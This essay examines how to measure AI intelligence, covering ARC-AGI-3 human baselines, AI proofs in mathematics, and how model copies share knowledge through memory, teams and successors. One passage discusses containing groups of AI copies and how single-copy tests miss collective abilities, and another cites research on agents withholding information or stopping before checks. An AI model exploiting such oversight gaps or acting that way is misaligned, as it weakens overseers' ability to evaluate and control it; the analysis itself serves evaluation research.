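The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to test ARC-AGI-3, and ten of them tried each game. They had no practice at the test, but most presumably had more general training from years at school and a good deal of time with computers, phones and games.

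The designers tried to exclude this background. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided games that resembled existing ones. But players still benefit from knowing that games have levels and that pressing a key usually moves something. One game gives the player three lives. Rakmat, the peasant who would not separate the log from the tools, would have had to discover all this himself.

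Schooling may also teach people to switch to a new rule when the old one fails, as the unschooled Kunene children's card sorting suggests. Giving ARC to adults who have never been to school would be very informative. If they did as well as the San Franciscans, that would be strong evidence that Core Knowledge is enough.

The way the foundation chose its games hides the problem further. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten players finished it, and sent the others back to the designers. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that every game passed this check. A typical person would probably not finish them all. The check removes games that most San Franciscans find baffling, but keeps games that only people with their upbringing find easy. Like IQ scores, the results therefore don't reveal the effect of something that all the players have learned.

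Chollet accepts that the test is centred on humans and argues that any measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks. This argument supports using human problems, but not assuming that people solve them with innate knowledge alone. He conceded in 2019 that psychologists don't know exactly what people are born knowing and that ARC might not capture it well.

The foundation also claims that human reasoning, unlike AI reasoning, isn't tied to knowledge of a particular field. The children in Indian markets are a counterexample, since their skill at giving change did not carry over to written arithmetic.

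### From under 1 per cent to 100

Knowledge learned from people can also hinder models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 per cent. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

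A few months later GPT-6 Astra finished the hidden games and used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Better set-ups can't explain all of this improvement, since scores in the standard set-up also rose, from below 1 per cent to 81 per cent. Companies may have trained their models on many similar games. Although the foundation can hide its own games, it can't inspect the training data of the models it tests.

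Practice on such games is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also improved at much else. Faisal notes that in the same year Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a skill that grid games don't teach. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation it invented as it went, and used this to plan its moves.

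So a score near 100 per cent on the hidden games is good evidence that a system can work out unfamiliar rules and goals in about as few steps as people do. It doesn't show how much training the system needed to gain this ability, and without that figure nobody can calculate its intelligence in Chollet's sense. The same is true of the human players. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that draws the right grid in the older puzzles has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems.

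The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Discounting prior knowledge will be even harder on these tasks. If Muthukrishna and Henrich are right that most new ideas combine older ones, how inventive a system seems will depend heavily on whose ideas it has already learned.

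## AI systems that learn from one another

People learn most of what they know from others, and AI systems now do something similar. Copies of a model can read one another's notes, work in teams and supply training material for the model that replaces them. How much they could gain from this depends partly on why humans outdid other animals, a question AI researchers have debated for years.

### What human history predicts

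One argument ties the likelihood of a sudden jump in AI ability to the reason humans dominate other animals. If humans dominate because they are better at innovating, or working things out from scratch, then some small change must have made a great difference, since human and ape brains are fairly similar. A small change in the design of an AI system might do the same. But humans may instead dominate because they are better at processing culture, or absorbing what earlier people worked out. Language models can already do this to some extent and can improve gradually, so in that case there is less reason to expect a sudden jump.

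Critics doubt that anyone can separate social learning from the ability to innovate from scratch. An inventor uses arithmetic, diagrams and habits of reasoning that came from other people. Innovating from scratch includes culture if it means inventing without direct help but with everything one has already learned. If it instead means what the same person would have invented without any culture, somebody has to decide how that person would have grown up, a problem that also arises when comparing apes with children.

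The prediction is doubtful even if the abilities are separate. A slow improvement in innate ability could lead to a sudden rise once inventions began to build on one another. The ability to process culture also appeared quickly by evolutionary standards, so the cultural explanation doesn't rule out sudden change either.

A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in what AI systems can do. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humans' sudden progress was a special case. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, and progress was sudden because so much learning had been lost before. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that early humans may already have been passing on as much knowledge as was worth the effort, until some other change made learning more valuable.

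*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives one writer's guesses at the main reason chimpanzees never developed advanced cultural skills: a 45 per cent chance that evolution did not select for these skills directly, 40 per cent that they are of little use to an animal without better general and social skills, and 15 per cent that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. If the first guess is right, AI developers don't face the same obstacle, because they can select for any skill they want. Only humans have developed these skills, so nobody can check the explanations against a second case.

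### Can a learner get beyond its teachers?

If intelligence is mainly the ability to absorb what others know, an AI system trained on human writing might learn everything people have written down and then stop improving.

*Limits to Learning* argues that data limits any intelligence, in a brain or a computer, and that individual brilliance adds little. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about building igloos and hunting local animals. The Romans and their successors used clumsy numerals for over a thousand years without inventing better ones. The Go program AlphaGo Zero did surpass centuries of human experience in days, but it could generate as much data as it needed by playing against itself. For most problems outside games, someone has to collect the data by trying things and failing.

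The essay's argument about data is harder to dismiss than its claim that chimpanzees and humans hardly differ in individual intelligence. That claim goes too far, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home hears much the same speech as a child there but doesn't learn to talk in sentences.

The AI researcher John Wentworth replies that blind search can't explain human discovery. Suppose an invention requires ten choices with ten options each, and only one combination works. A tribe that tried a thousand of the ten billion combinations each year would need about five million years on average to find the right one. People must therefore have some way of guessing which few ideas are worth trying. This argument is weaker if each correct choice brings some benefit by itself, because the tribe could then settle the choices one at a time in at most a hundred trials. Much of culture probably did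 build up in such small steps, but Wentworth seems to be right about the discoveries that bring no reward until several parts are in place.

He also points out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned. The essay *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language gave humans a large advantage that can't be gained twice. If people are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, AI systems might become geniuses without becoming incomprehensibly intelligent. A commenter replied that language is a crude way to pass on knowledge, because an exceptional person can rarely train a student to the same level. A copied model has all the original's skills, and merging two models may also become possible. If passing on knowledge made humans powerful, AI systems could have a much larger advantage of the same kind.

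The essayist agreed, but thought the source of the advantage mattered. If each copy is only about as intelligent as a person, people can keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them. They can also check each copy before letting it join the others, and limit the memory and computing power the group shares. The commenter thought this made little practical difference, because a group of AI systems far more capable than any human group would be as hard to oversee as a single brilliant system.

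The commenter is probably right about a group that has already worked together freely for a long time. But the author's precautions come before that point, and they are possible only if the ability depends on collaboration. Where the ability lies also matters for testing, because a tester who examines one copy can find an ability that each copy has but will miss most of an ability that depends on what the copies share.

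### A geometry problem from 1946

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether AI can go beyond human knowledge, because nobody has solved them and mathematicians can check an AI system's proof. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

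Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős improved on this by using a less obvious distance within the grid. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. From most points in a large grid, you can therefore reach another point at a distance of √65 by moving 1 step one way and 8 the other, or 4 and 7. Counting every direction, there are 16 such points, which makes about 8*n* pairs. If you then shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, all those pairs are one unit apart. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of pairs rises slowly:

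pairs = n^(1 + C / log log n)

Here *C* is a constant, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 in any arrangement. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 grows slowly, reaching 10 only when *n* is around 10⁷¹, but any fixed δ above zero is enough to contradict the conjecture.

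The points of the grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect used more and more primes within this one number system, whereas the model kept a fixed set of primes and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. In these systems each prime splits into more and more factors, and different combinations of the factors give different directions in which two points can be one unit apart. The number of directions grows fast enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the larger systems.

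### Old ingredients in a new combination

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon et al., 2026) traces the main ingredients of the proof to earlier work in number theory, including a theory of endless sequences of number systems that other mathematicians had used to design codes and pack spheres. Alon, Bloom and their seven colleagues simplified the proof and added their own comments, in which they disagree about how original it was.

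Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as the nine spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together. Thomas Bloom explains that, to find it, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise his grid, and know the relevant number theory. Few people would have met all four conditions.

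Other comments make the discovery sound harder. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of using increasingly complicated number systems, but he found the idea intimidating because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Sawin explains that the more natural approach, picking one number system and letting the number of points grow, gives Erdős's result again whichever system you pick, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Arul Shankar considers the proof extremely ingenious and concludes that AI models can have original ideas.

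Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He thinks this proof would need only a few, such as to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid and let the number systems grow. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to require a major new idea. He spent an evening wondering whether AI would soon make mathematicians obsolete, and was relieved to learn of his mistake. He still expects AI to solve problems soon that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

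So a system that learned from human writing can discover things that no human knows. The result may show only that AI can combine existing ideas, but if Muthukrishna and Henrich are right, most human inventions are combinations too, so this would not be much of a limit. Bloom's four conditions also suggest why a model might have an advantage. This system had access to knowledge that different specialists had built up separately, and it could explore an unpromising idea for longer than most people would.

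According to Shankar, the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, tried many ideas quickly, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one, which suggests that it wasn't searching blindly. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the reasoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*, so most readers can't check how many failed attempts there were. Wood says that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. If the author were human, she would assume that they hadn't known of that work and had found the ideas independently, but she can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature.

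People then learned from the model. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues also used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had thought about that problem before, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. A test of the model would not measure what people learned from it, just as a human intelligence test does not measure what others learn from the person tested.

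### The Riemann hypothesis

AI systems then solved harder problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026 and released 706 significant results at once the next month, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove it, but that attempt produced a new result that Anthropic presented as extending mathematicians' ideas.

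This proof could be a better test of whether AI only recombines what it has learned. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. Nobody can yet say which of these the proof contains, if either. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Checking programs confirmed within a day that it is correct, but they don't identify the ideas that made it work.

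Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports the first reactions to the new proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but at first glance he saw "completely different ingredients" in the new one. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much is existing technique.

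Credit is also difficult to divide. Alpöge said that he directed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Meanwhile, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person and a human–AI team solved the problem independently at about the same time, much as Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection.

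Mathematics suits AI for much the same reason as Go does. A computer can easily check a model's proofs without an experiment. These results are therefore strong evidence that human knowledge is not a general limit on AI, but weak evidence that an AI system could learn far more than people know about a disease without new data from patients or laboratories.

### Four routes for passing on knowledge

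The model in the unit distance case learned from people, but AI systems can also learn from one another. Whether a test detects this depends on what the tester measures. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, observe that researchers usually test AI systems either as individuals or as groups, and neglect how the individual and the group affect each other. They also argue that someone who normally solves problems with other people will seem less intelligent when tested alone.

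A developer can spread what an AI system has learned in four ways:

- **Copying the model.** Every copy starts with the same parameters and so with the same skills. Making more copies adds no knowledge.
- **Training a successor.** The developer collects records of what many copies did, selects the useful ones and trains the next model on them. This takes time and loses some detail, but the next model no longer has to look the knowledge up.
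- **Shared memory.** Copies write notes, methods or results in a common store. Other copies can use them almost at once, although nobody's parameters change.
- **Teams.** Several copies divide a task, exchange information and check each other's work. When the task ends, they keep nothing unless someone saves it.

Henrich's model of cultural evolution was designed for people, but it also illustrates the benefits and limits of copying among AI systems. With perfect copying, the population of five that lost about 0.8 units of skill per generation would instead gain about 2.2. But progress in the model also depends on how much individuals vary. If copies of an AI system varied a tenth as much as the people, 1,000 of them would gain only about 0.75 units per generation, even with perfect copying. Perfect copying is therefore most useful when the copies also work on different problems or try different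 methods.

A tester could measure a frozen copy alone (one with fixed parameters and no access to the memory), a copy with the shared memory, a team, or the next model. Here is what each route should do to those four results:

| Route | Frozen copy alone | Copy with shared memory | Team | Next model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | Same as the original | Same as the original | Better if the task can be divided | No effect |
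| Training a successor | No effect on the old model | No effect on the old model | No effect on the old model | Better |
| Shared memory | No effect | Better where a note applies | Better if members use the notes | Better only if developers train it on the notes |
| Teams without lasting notes | No effect | No effect | Better or worse, depending on the task | Better only if developers train it on records of the work |

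A frozen copy of an AI model tested alone would get about the same score every month, however much the other copies had discovered. Its score would be accurate but a poor guide to what the whole system could do.

### A thousand learners for a month

Suppose there are 100,000 methods that a model hasn't learned, and each of 1,000 copies learns one a day for 30 days. No two copies learn the same method, so together they learn 30,000. Half of these, or 15,000, end up in a shared memory. A tester then draws 100 questions evenly from the 100,000 methods, and a copy can answer a question only if it has the right method.

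A copy that relies on its own month of learning has 30 methods, so it can expect to answer

100 × 30 / 100,000 = 0.03 questions

A copy with the shared memory can expect to answer

100 × 15,000 / 100,000 = 15 questions

Suppose also that the developer trains the next model on the memory, and that it retains 60 per cent of the methods.

| Who takes the test | Methods available | Expected correct answers |
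|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy alone | 0 | 0 |
| One copy with only its own month of learning | 30 | 0.03 |
| A team of five such copies | 150 | 0.15 |
| A copy with the shared memory | 15,000 | 15 |
| The next model alone | 9,000 | 9 |

The copy with the shared memory does 500 times as well as the copy that learned alone, although the two have identical parameters and reason equally well. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that the first was far more intelligent.

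The advantage depends on the copies learning different things. If each copy picked its methods at random, many would learn the same ones, and the group would end up with about 26,000 methods instead of 30,000. With half of them in the memory, the expected score would be 13. If every copy learned the same method each day, the group would have only 30 methods after a month, and the memory would hold 15. A copy with the memory alone would then answer 0.015 questions on average, half as many as a copy that had kept its own notes.

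The memory also helps only with problems that a stored method applies to. If 60 of the 100 questions needed methods that no copy had ever learned, and the tester drew the other 40 as before, the expected score would fall from 15 to 6. Neither the lone learner nor the copy with the memory would gain anything on the 60 new problems. In practice, it is less clear which problems the memory can help with, because stored methods can sometimes be combined to solve a new problem, as old methods were in the unit distance proof.

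### Experiments with teams

A team of five agents often does about five times as much computing as one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same total amount of computing. Suppose one agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem and a computer can check its answers. Five independent attempts would then solve 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, of the problems. A team that solved 80 per cent with the same amount of computing would do much better than a single attempt, but slightly worse than five agents working separately.

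Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (words and word parts) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from reading and writing more.

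Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by matching token budgets across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams tended to help little once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the problems. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures may have changed, but dividing a task will still be wasteful if each part depends on the one before.

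Hangfan Zhang and colleagues (2025) used nine benchmarks to compare several methods in which copies of a model debate the answer. The debates often did no better than asking one model several times and taking its most common answer, even when the debates used more computing. Debates between different models worked better, probably because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Teams can also fail in ways that a single agent can't. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure. Some agents withheld information their teammates needed, ignored what teammates had told them, repeated finished steps, or stopped before anyone had checked the result. As with the collective intelligence factor in human groups, a team's score depends on how its members work together as well as on what each can do.

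### Experiments with memory

Memory can help a great deal when the same kind of problem keeps coming up. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep notes from one question to the next without changing their parameters. One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 per cent to 99 per cent after it found a short program that solved such puzzles and saved it for reuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only about 9 points on a difficult test of science questions, where one answer is less help with the next. The invented example shows the same pattern, since a stored method there helps greatly with the problems it fits and not at all with others.

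In that experiment each model kept its own notes. Sharing notes among many copies should spread good methods faster, but also mistakes. Zidi Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that retrieves the record of a similar past task tends to produce a similar answer, so an error in the record can lead to further errors. Suppose one in 20 of the methods in the invented example is wrong. A lone learner would have one or two wrong methods that nobody else would see. The shared memory would have 750, and all 1,000 copies could read them and base new notes on them.

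A shared memory could also make the copies too alike. Copies that always consult the same notes might all build on the first success and neglect the alternatives, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer reliably catch mistakes in a proof. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer can check the proof only if someone writes out every step. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing the intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

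The agents started from libraries of Lean proofs that people had built up over years, and they could also build on what other agents had proved. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so an agent can rely on a proved result without trusting whoever wrote it. But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so it was useful for the agents to check each other's statements. Few other fields check shared results so strictly.

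The project shows that a team of AI agents can build a long, correct argument with almost no human help. It didn't include a single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. One agent with the same computing budget and libraries might also have finished the proof, though it would probably have taken much longer than eleven days.
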